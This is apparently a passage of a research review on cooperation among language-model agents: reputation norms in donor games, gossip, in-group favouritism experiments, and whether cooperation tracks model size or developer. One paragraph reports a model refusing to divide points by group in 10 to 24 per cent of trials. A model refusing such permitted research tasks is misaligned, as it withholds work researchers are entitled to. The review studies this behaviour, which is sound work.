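Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. The exception was Llama 2 7B, whose judgements hardly depended on the recipient's reputation. Most models also approved of donors who helped bad recipients but differed on donors who refused, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

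Pires and colleagues then simulated how much cooperation the models' norms would support. The 100 simulated players were simple programs that always helped, never helped or helped only those with good reputations, and they tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and a small share of actions and judgements went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, average cooperation was about 0.96 for norms near stern judging, 0.75 for those near simple standing, 0.51 for those near image scoring and 0.24 for those near shunning. GPT-4o's norm was close to simple standing but supported little cooperation, because the model sometimes approved of refusing to help a recipient with a good reputation.

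These figures assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. If people form their own opinions, stern judging can badly damage cooperation. Suppose Ana thinks Ben is good, Carla thinks he is bad, and Dev refuses to help him. Under stern judging, Ana now thinks badly of Dev and Carla thinks well of him, so they disagree about Dev as well as Ben. Under image scoring, both think badly of Dev, so they still disagree only about Ben. Of the norms compared in the simulation, Llama 3.3 70B's produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation and was much less affected by the change.

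The best way for a model to judge others depends on whether there is a shared record of their behaviour, such as a marketplace's ratings. It may also depend on how many people an action affects. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studied groups, where under the stable norms members help only when everyone is in good standing. Language models acting as judges tended to be too forgiving to reliably prevent exploitation.

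Instructions can also change the norm a model uses. When Pires and colleagues told a subset of the models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model in that subset moved towards image scoring. With public reputations, that change would be worse for cooperation if the model had been using simple standing.

### Do larger models judge better?

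Pires and colleagues report that most model families moved from image scoring towards simple standing as versions and sizes increased. They treat this as a shift to a more complex norm, since simple standing requires attention to the recipient as well as the act. But newer versions differ in training too, and two comparisons within one generation give a less tidy picture:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
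|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: hardly considers the recipient's reputation | 13B: between simple standing and image scoring |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: between simple standing and image scoring | 27B: between shunning and image scoring |

The larger Llama 2 model made better use of the recipient's reputation than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma 2 model was closer than the smaller one to the norm that supported the least cooperation in the simulation. Gemma 2 27B would often give a donor a bad reputation after it met a recipient with a bad reputation, whatever the donor did, and bad reputations would spread.

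Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B differ even more. The 8B model falls between shunning and image scoring, while the 70B model is close to stern judging. But the two models come from different releases, so size may not be the reason they differ.

### Gossip between self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record. In many real settings nobody keeps one, and people rely on what others tell them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents told to maximise their own long-term payoff would cooperate based on gossip.

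They first worked out what perfectly self-interested players would do in a donor game where partners never meet twice and every player alternates between donor and recipient. If a player values a point in the next round at *γ* points now, helping costs *c* now and can bring in *b* × *γ* when the player is next a recipient. Helping can therefore be worthwhile when *γ* is at least *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a future point must be worth at least a third of a present one. This is the same ratio as in the earlier condition, but here it is the minimum for patience rather than for knowledge of records.

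This only works if the game has no known end and news of a refusal reaches later donors. If only the two players involved know what happened, a self-interested donor should never help. Gossip can solve this problem but isn't guaranteed to, because if everyone ignores it and refuses to help, no player gains by being the only one who helps.

In ALIGN, a system by Zhu and colleagues, the recipient sends a public message about each donor, using one of five tones. In the harsher messages, the recipient warns the donor that others may exclude it. The agents read these messages alongside their own memories before deciding whether to help.

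Zhu and colleagues also ran the game without gossip, so later donors could not find out whether a model had helped. GPT-4o Mini still helped in 36 per cent of its decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8 per cent. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped. GPT-4o Mini cannot have been responding to reputation, because donors knew nothing about a recipient's past. Its help may have been generosity or a failure to follow the incentives.

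Cooperation and total payoffs rose when agents could gossip, across the eight models and several environments, including a simulated marketplace. Agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. They could also check what others said against their own experience, which limited the harm from false messages. A plain good-or-bad label could not fully replace the written messages.

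Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, while chat models often cooperate when it isn't in their interest. The results without gossip support the claim about chat models mainly for GPT-4o Mini, since two of the other three chat models never helped and the third rarely did.

The two models that helped without gossip are both small, judging by product tier, while Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, never did. This is the opposite of what you would expect if larger models were kinder, but the four models come from four developers, so something other than size may explain the difference.

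Reputation may also work less well when different models play together. *CoopEval* (2026) compared reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation, and found that a detailed reputation system raised total welfare only from 7 per cent to 23 per cent of the way to the best possible outcome.

### From judging to paying

In *Emergence of Reputation-Based Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa (2026) tested whether helpers could hold out against free-riders. Their agents saw traces of one another's behaviour and could donate any amount. Strategies were written prompts that evolved as agents passed them from one generation to the next. Resistance to free-riders varied more than tenfold across four underlying models.

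The best predictor of resistance was how sharply a model distinguished between cooperative and uncooperative recipients, which is essentially image scoring. Following L1, the contrite member of the leading eight, did not predict it. The models differed in how much they rewarded cooperators and punished defectors, but only strict exclusion of defectors predicted resistance. This ranking of causes is tentative because, with only four models, several traits could correlate with resistance by chance.

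Horibe and colleagues conclude that their agents never used a norm more sophisticated than image scoring when choosing their own donations. Pires and colleagues found that several models, when judging donors, accepted that a donor may refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation. The experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model that can apply a sophisticated norm when judging others may not follow it when acting.

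It is harder to show that models will pay to reward helpful recipients than to show that they judge recipients well. Refusing a free-rider saves the donor money, so a purely selfish model would refuse every defector, along with everybody else. A donor gives up money only by helping, so the test is whether it helps recipients with good records when doing so is costly. Leng and Yuan found that several models reciprocated directly and indirectly to a similar degree, but this doesn't settle the matter, because helping was free in 48 of their 120 payoff pairs.

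An experiment could measure both abilities in the same model. Researchers would first ask the model to judge a set of recipients, which would show how well it reads their records. They would then let it help each recipient, raising the amount it must give up from zero. The amount at which it stops helping good recipients would show how much it will give up to reward them. Repeating this with two sizes from one generation, such as the two Gemma 2 models, would show whether either ability grows with size.

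There is some evidence that small and large models differ in their ability to use an individual's record. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models on cases where an individual's record conflicted with a group label. The four smallest models followed the label, and the other 11 followed the record.

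## Do models favour members of their own group?

In several experiments, models treated other players better when they shared a group label, even though the label gave no information about how those players had behaved. It is harder to tell how much of this favouritism comes from the label and how much from what the players have seen each other do.

### Favouritism from a label alone

The broadest evidence comes from *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), which tested how 77 models continued ordinary sentence openings such as "We are". In the 2023 preprint of the same title, each model wrote 2,000 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". All but four of the preprint's 56 models were more likely to write something positive after "We are" than after "They are", and all but six were more likely to write something negative after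 "They are".

These sentences show an association in the models' writing, but nobody gains or loses anything from them. Companies and clubs also often describe themselves in sentences that begin "We are", so the positive endings may partly reflect who usually writes such sentences.

Minimal-group experiments test favouritism more directly. In *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), Messi Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups before a single allocation. According to Chen, the agents favoured their own group and gave up nothing by doing so. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) also cites this study as reproducing the effect seen in humans.

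In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) also tested labels in longer simulations, running six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in societies of 20 agents. Half the agents had the invented label Kappa and half had Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose whether to compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise, or gossip about a third agent.

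Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. Lee measured bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. When the prompt hid the partner's label, the bias stayed within 0.008 of zero for all six models. When the prompt showed the labels, the bias ranged from 0.014 for OLMo 2 to 0.100 for Qwen3.

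In one run, a Qwen3 agent labelled Kappa had the same trust score, 0.50, for two partners, one labelled Tilon and the other Kappa. It greeted the Tilon partner neutrally and, on the next turn, complimented the Kappa partner. When agents could see labels, they mostly withheld friendly gestures from the other group and did not criticise or gossip more. An auditor who only counted each type of action could therefore miss the bias. Lee recommends checking who receives each action and how the groups fare over time.

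Most of the bias probably comes from agents responding to the labels of partners they hardly knew, rather than returning earlier favours. Lee describes the bias as compounding over 500 turns, but 20 agents form 190 possible pairs, so each pair met fewer than three times on average.

The bias persisted when the prompt showed only the agent's own label and its partner's, but it shrank to between 34 and 80 per cent of its earlier size. In another condition, agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their turns. The bias did not increase in any model, and Qwen3's fell from 0.100 to 0.062, although theories of conflict over resources suggest that scarcity should increase favouritism. The scarcity was mild, however, because compliments remained free and unlimited.

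Group labels also affect whose answers a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all chose the same wrong one. Without group labels, the models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. This rose to 16.4 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own arbitrary colour group, and fell to 4.2 per cent when they belonged to the other group. The other-group label therefore had a larger effect than the own-group label. It reduced errors here because the peers were wrong, but it would presumably also lead models to reject correct answers.

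When the models reasoned step by step, these rates were much closer, at 8.0 and 4.8 per cent. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), the in-group consisted of agents with similar personas. Soffer and colleagues report that these agents also adopted wrong answers more often from peers who resembled them.

Models seem to treat humans differently from other out-groups. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents divided points between two others. They favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but not when the prompt described it as entirely human. The bias could return if the agents were unsure whether the others were human. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that models did not significantly discount the answers of a human majority.

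In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B refused to divide anything by group in 10 to 24 per cent of minimal-group trials when it had no persona, but in fewer than 5 per cent when it had an agreeable or disagreeable one. When it did choose, it showed modest favouritism. An average over only the completed trials leaves out these refusals.

### Separating the label from the history

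In Lee's long simulations, group labels and past treatment can both influence an agent's choice. Chen separated these two influences in an experiment with 15 OpenAI models, three Claude models and about 4,400 small societies.

A standard society has eight agents in two groups of four, and the groups have arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides 10 points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent's log records what it gave, what it received, from whom, and which group everyone belonged to. After ten rounds, the log has about 30 entries.

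Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, with no memory of the earlier decisions in the series. It allocates 10 points between an in-group candidate and an out-group candidate, and its favouritism score is the first candidate's points minus the second's. If it gives them 7 and 3, it scores 4. Some prompts include the log and some show the labels, so Chen can find each effect by subtraction:

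label effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

Chen ran two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent must give all 10 points to the two candidates, and the prompt states that it will receive nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent can also keep points, so each point it gives away is a point it loses. The results for GPT-4.1 Mini show how much this matters:

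| | Free version | Costly version |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| History effect | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Both together | 6.65 | 5.61 |

The label accounts for 94 per cent of the combined effect in the free version but only a third in the costly version, where history accounts for the rest.

Chen attributes the small history effects in the free version to a ceiling. This explanation fits GPT-5.6 Terra, whose label effect of 9.57 is less than half a point below the maximum score of 10. It fits GPT-4.1 Mini less well, because that model's score could have risen by nearly 4 more points.

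When the model couldn't keep any points, the wording of the task also encouraged extreme choices. The original prompt said that GPT-4.1 Mini would receive nothing, and the model gave all 10 points to one candidate in 54 to 58 per cent of its decisions. Deleting that statement cut the share to 25 per cent, although the model still couldn't keep any points. Adding the option to keep points cut it to zero. Chen thinks that splitting points it can't keep invites the model to act out its group membership.

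In the costly version, the more points a model keeps, the less favouritism it can show. An agent that keeps 8.7 of its 10 points has only 1.3 left to give, so its favouritism cannot exceed 1.3. Without a history, the models usually kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. With a history, nearly all the models kept less than 3, so they could show much more favouritism.

Suppose favouritism is measured as the in-group candidate's gift minus the other candidate's, and an agent always gives three quarters of its gifts to the in-group candidate. If it gives away 4 points, the candidates get 3 and 1, and its favouritism is 2. If a history of generous play leads it to give away 8, they get 6 and 2, and its favouritism is 4. The measured effect of history is 2, but the agent has only become more generous. Comparing the in-group's share of the gifts would show whether history changed the preference itself.

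### Results across the models

Every model with a substantial label effect when giving was free had a smaller one when giving had a cost. In the costly version, the history effect was usually larger than the label effect.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
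| GPT-4o Mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.62 | 1.91 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.99 | 1.91 | 8.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 | 5.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

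The other four OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3 and o4-mini, had history effects between 4.1 and 7.2 points in the costly version.

In most models, the history effect grew as agents played more rounds, up to a limit that differed by model. It also extended to strangers. When GPT-4.1 Mini had to choose between two newcomers identified only by their group labels, a history with other members of those groups added about 3.5 points of favouritism.

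The effect of history was smaller in larger societies, where an agent has more names to connect with each group. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it fell from 5.95 points with two agents in each group to 3.49 with nine. When one group had three agents and the other had nine, the effect was stronger among agents in the smaller group (5.8 points against 4.3).

The size of these effects depends heavily on wording. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for GPT-4o. The effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings for nine stronger models, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine.

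Agents in the same society share a history and are not independent, so the sample size for each estimate is the number of societies, which ranges from four to eight. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the history effect runs from 2.95 to 4.59. The result with the plain-prose prompt falls far outside this interval, so the interval greatly understates the uncertainty about how the model would behave under a different prompt.

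### What happens when the history changes

To find out why history leads to favouritism, Chen replaced the ten rounds of play with scripted ones. In one script each group favours itself, in another everyone divides the points equally, and in a third the agent's own group favours the other group.

In a fourth script, the records of two individuals contradict their groups' behaviour. Each group favours its own members, but the in-group candidate has always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, while the out-group candidate has given it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism in the costly version with labels hidden. A negative number means the out-group candidate received more.

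| Model | Groups favour themselves | Equal sharing | Own group favours the other | Generous outsider, stingy insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
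| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After equal sharing, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in all 18 models. After the agent's own group had favoured the other side, all 18 models favoured the other side too. This is good evidence against a fixed preference for the in-group. It also makes it less likely that the models were repeating accounts of minimal-group experiments from their training data, since people in those experiments favour their own side.

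Chen also checked how agents could favour their own group when the prompt hid the group labels. The candidates still had the same names as in the log, such as A3 or A7, so an agent could recognise them. When Chen gave the candidates new names and left the log unchanged, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The favouritism that remained without labels therefore came mostly from agents recognising individuals.

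When the labels were visible, new names made no difference in 11 of the 15 models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points in the others. The models could connect an unfamiliar candidate with the group's past behaviour from the label alone. Chen's results are compatible with Lee's, although Chen presents the test with hidden labels as a correction. Lee also found no bias when labels were hidden from the start, and the bias Lee thought auditors would miss was in who received the friendly actions.

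Chen concludes from these tests that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. They favour their own group if its members have favoured each other, and they extend this treatment to strangers who share the group's label. A known individual's record can outweigh the group's behaviour if the model can keep track of that record.

The scripted results could also come from direct reciprocity. Chen describes an agent's log as containing only allocations that the agent made or received. If both groups favour themselves, the agent's team-mates have been generous to it and outsiders have not, so an agent that reciprocated would favour its team-mates. It would also treat everyone alike after equal sharing, stop favouring team-mates who had favoured the other group, and reward the generous outsider.

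Repayment cannot explain all of the favouritism. In another script, the log contained only the agent's own past allocations, so the agent had no favours to return. Thirteen of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their own group by 4.5 to 8.2 points, apparently because they continued the pattern of their earlier choices. Repaying individuals also cannot explain favouritism towards strangers, though an agent might be repaying the whole group for what some members did. Researchers could separate conformity from repayment by showing an agent only allocations in which it took no part.

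### Models that usually share equally

Three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no group favouritism in live play. Astra gave 5 points to each candidate in 590 of 592 replies, even when it could have kept some for itself. Equal splits are also common in dictator games, but here the model kept nothing.

Astra favoured its own group mainly when it saw other agents favour theirs. It did so by 5.61 points after seeing a history in which both groups had favoured their own members, by 4.96 when the history included only the other agents' choices, and by 0.23 when it included only Astra's own. Chen explains that Astra looked neutral in live play because every agent started with an equal split, so there was no favouritism to copy. Placing a few biased agents among Astra agents would test whether Astra stays neutral when some of the other agents are not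 copies of it.

Sonnet 5.5 responded to the scripts in much the same way, but Opus 5.5 favoured the other group by 3.23 points when its own group had done so, and favoured its own group by only 0.83 points when that was the behaviour it observed. Opus therefore seems to copy generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group. Chen did not run the most capable Claude model and repeated only six tests on three others, so there is much less evidence about Anthropic's models than about OpenAI's.

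### Betrayal, scandal and offers to change groups

If agents favour a group because of what its members do, they should stop when those members turn against them. In one set of scripts, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with them. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models gave much less to members who had taken no active part. The agents kept about 8 or 9 out of 10 points for themselves and did not give more to the other group instead.

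Agents in societies with three groups could also pay 3 of their 10 points to leave their group. In 14 of the 15 models, between 92 and 100 per cent of agents mistreated by their own group did so. Some agents mistreated by another group also paid to leave, even though they had said they would stay, and most of these joined the neutral third group. A model's stated loyalty was therefore a poor guide to what it did when it could pay to leave.

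Chen compared three ways to repair the damage after members of a group betrayed one of their own. Fifteen neutral rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after the culprits apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. In 14 of the 15 models, the reprimand also did most to restore the agents' stated attachment to their group. This supports Chen's account, because a reprimand shows that the group rejects what the culprits did. In the stronger models, victims still gave the culprits almost nothing, whichever repair Chen used.

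When a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating, 14 models cut that member's allocation to zero, but the agents treated the rest of the group almost exactly as before. Some of the smaller models and o3 were more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than towards one from the other group, by 1 to 4.3 points. Conformity doesn't obviously explain this leniency, since the cheating was the same in both cases.

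Chen predicted that if a tournament winner shared the prize with their group, the agent would see the group as more generous and treat its other members better. But the amounts it allocated to them hardly changed, except in the two smallest models. Chen suggests that agents learn a group's norm from repeated behaviour, while a single act changes only the individual's reputation.

Chen offered agents a free move to another group in societies where some groups were much richer. In eight models no agents accepted, and in another six at most 10 per cent did. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded far more agents in some models. Every GPT-4o Mini agent and 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents moved, but no more than 3 per cent did in six of the newer or reasoning models, and at most 2 per cent in the three Claude models.

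After moving to a new group, agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers from that group over strangers from their old one. GPT-5.6 Luna, o3 and several others still rewarded former team-mates who had treated them well, while Terra and o4-mini favoured only their new group.

Showing agents' wealth also weakened group favouritism. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured its own group by 6.7 points when the prompt hid each agent's wealth, but by only 4.0 points when the prompt showed it. Rich agents favoured their own group less than poor agents did. In GPT-4.1, favouritism was 1.2 points among rich agents and 5.5 among poor agents. Adding an apparently neutral detail to an agent's profile can therefore change how much the group label matters.

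### Do larger models favour their group more?

The label effect does not rise steadily with product tier. In Chen's free task, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had larger label effects than their Mini versions, but GPT-4.1 had a smaller one than GPT-4.1 Mini. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Terra had a larger effect than both Luna and Sol. Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had none. Trust bias shows no clear trend with size in Lee's models either. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both have about 8 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1's trust bias was 0.033 and Qwen3's was 0.100.

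The clearest difference between tiers appears when an individual's record conflicts with the behaviour of the group. In three OpenAI families, the Mini model sided with its group and the full-size model sided with the generous outsider:

| Family | Mini model | Full-size model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.11 | −1.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.31 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.77 | −5.70 |

These comparisons are better than most because each pair belongs to one generation, though the tiers may differ in training as well as size. The small reasoning model o4-mini also sided with the individual (−4.22), as did Luna (−8.83), which appears to be the lowest tier of GPT-5.6. Capability therefore explains the results better than tier. The weaker models may rely on the group because they cannot reliably remember who gave what across about 30 log entries.

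When group labels were visible, mid-capability models relied less on a partner's individual record. GPT-4.1 moved from −1.62 to about +0.5, and GPT-4o from −1.27 to about +1.4, so both slightly favoured the stingy team-mate. A more capable model may be better at judging partners individually, but a prominent label can still affect its choice. Rewarding a generous outsider is closer to reciprocity than to unconditional kindness, so this result does not show that stronger models are more cooperative in general.

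Leng and Yuan found that group effects appear more often in higher-capacity models. In Chen's larger sample, this does not generally hold for labels. It has somewhat more support for history, which had a larger effect in the full-size model in all three of the families above. But newer models do not follow that pattern consistently, since Luna had a larger history effect than Sol, and Astra had almost none in live play.

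Chen also wrongly lists Leng and Yuan's study among earlier designs in which the decider gave up nothing by its allocation. In most of Leng and Yuan's payoff pairs, the model's choice affected its own payoff, so label effects had already appeared in a game where the model's own points were at stake.

Leng and Yuan's result conflicts less than it might seem with Chen's claim that a large label effect appears only when the model gives up nothing by favouring its group. When models had to give something up in Chen's study, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still had a label effect of between 1.3 and 4.4 points. We can't tell whether Leng and Yuan's effects were larger, because their coefficients do not measure how many points a model would give up.

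## Does cooperation follow model size, generation or developer?

Group favouritism does not steadily rise or fall with model size. Whether larger models cooperate more is harder to judge, because few comparisons vary size while keeping data, architecture and post-training the same. A fair comparison would also have the models play the same games against the same partners. Even models from one developer and generation may differ in training as well as size, since developers often train small models to imitate the answers of larger ones.

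An invented example shows what can go wrong in a mixed sample:

| Developer | Parameters (billions) | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 30% |
| A | 8 | 25% |
| A | 14 | 20% |
| B | 32 | 80% |
| B | 70 | 75% |
| B | 120 | 70% |

Each developer's models cooperate less as they get larger, but across all six models cooperation rises steeply with size. The three smaller models cooperate 25 per cent of the time on average and the three larger ones 75 per cent. The overall rise appears because developer B makes bigger models, and its models are more cooperative for some reason other than size, perhaps post-training.

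### Families with published sizes

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Its author, Raad Bin Tareaf, ran 12 open-weight models through several games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game. All players in a game ran on the same model. These are the results for Qwen3 and two models from the earlier Qwen2.5 generation:

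| Model | Prisoner's dilemma cooperation | Public goods contribution, round 1 | Public goods contribution, round 10 | Distance from human play, 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.576 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 50% | 50% | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 57% | 79% | 0.224 |

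The 11–20 game tests how many steps ahead a player thinks. Each of two players requests a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player who requests exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. A player who expects the other to request 20 does best by requesting 19, which earns 39 points. A player who foresees this will request 18, and so on. People most often request 17.

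The distance in the table is the average shift needed to make a model's requests match the human ones, as a share of the nine-point range. The shift is 5.7 points for Qwen3 4B, so it must have requested mostly numbers close to 11, and about 0.6 points for Qwen3 32B. Larger Qwen3 models therefore play this game more like people do, although the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models plays it slightly less like people than the smaller one.

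Cooperation does not consistently follow model size, generation or developer. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rises from 0 to 100 per cent between the two smallest Qwen3 models, then dips at larger sizes. In the public goods game, larger Qwen3 models contribute less, but the larger Qwen2.5 model contributes more. Qwen3 32B cooperates in 95 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds but contributes nothing by the end of the public goods game, so a researcher who ran only one of these games could report that cooperation rises with size or that it falls, depending on the game.

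The Qwen3 results also depend on details of the prompt. Cooperation by the 14B model fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options. An instruction to reason step by step lowered the 8B model's cooperation by 99 points. The study also ran on one consumer graphics card, which has too little memory for the roughly 64 gigabytes that a 32-billion-parameter model's parameters occupy at normal precision. Bin Tareaf must therefore have run Qwen3 32B in compressed form, which can change a model's answers.

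Cooperation differed as much between model generations as between model sizes. Qwen1.5 7B cooperated in 7 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5 7B, which has about as many parameters, cooperated in every round.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the most striking evidence that larger models cooperate more. It compared Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 32 and 72 billion, having two copies of each model play 50 rounds together. When the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and asked for an immediate answer, Llama 3 8B cooperated 2 per cent of the time and the other three models always cooperated.

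They then changed the prompt one step at a time. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent. The figures in the last row are approximate because they come from a measure of how far both players' choices are from constant defection.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unnamed task, options "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
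| The same, with rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Options "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |
| Named game, step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 | 22 | 14 |

The gap between the two Llama models almost disappears when they reason before choosing, because both then defect. With neutral option names, the smaller model cooperates more on average, though its rate varies widely between runs. The larger models seem to respond to the word "Cooperate" more than to the payoffs. Llama 3 8B seems to respond to the name of the game, since it cooperates far more when the prompt describes an ordinary task with the same payoffs.

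Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated six dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral option names. Llama 3 70B cooperated slightly more than the 8B model in five of them, but in the sixth the 8B model cooperated 95 per cent of the time and the 70B model 39 per cent. Qwen2.5 72B almost never cooperated, and it cooperated less than the 32B model in all six.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured which option each model favoured at successive layers. In Llama 3 8B, the probability of cooperating rose to 95 per cent near the end, then fell to 39 per cent in the final layer. In Llama 3 70B, it fell only from 97 to 82 per cent. They argue that the size of this late fall matches how often models cooperate after reasoning, but they interpret the 70B model's result the wrong way round. That model almost always defected after reasoning, although it had the highest final probability of cooperating.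 Their intervention in the 8B model is better evidence, because setting one component of a middle layer to different values moved the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 92.5 per cent.

Cooperation depended as much on the partner as on the model. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round with either Qwen model, but when it played Llama 3 8B, both soon defected almost all the time. Cooperation rates from games between identical copies are therefore a poor guide to how a large model would treat a smaller one.

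There is little other evidence from models with published sizes. The larger GPT-OSS model cooperated more than the smaller one when both could see two past rounds, but the difference mostly disappeared when they could see more rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that smaller models often exhausted a shared resource in an earlier simulation called GovSim. That may reflect poor planning as much as unwillingness to share.

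### Twenty-five models from seven developers

Affonso offers the broadest comparison of developers, covering 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions and in coordination games, where success rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent. In cooperation games, however, the rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

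The cooperation rate is an average over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource, a restaurant bill that the diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only when fewer than 60 per cent of people go. These games involve rather different decisions. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, one defector and one cooperator earn 7 points between them, while two cooperators earn 6, so mutual cooperation does not maximise the total. In the bar game, it is not obvious which choice is cooperative.

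Affonso had sixteen models, mostly from cheaper tiers, play against each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger commercial models, marked with an asterisk below, played only against the fixed programs. The last column, calculated from Affonso's counts, gives the share of rounds in which the partner had cooperated in the previous round. All figures are percentages.

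| Model | Cooperation rate | After-help rate | After-harm rate | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6* | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5* | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 | 50 |
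| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1* | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4* | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 66 |
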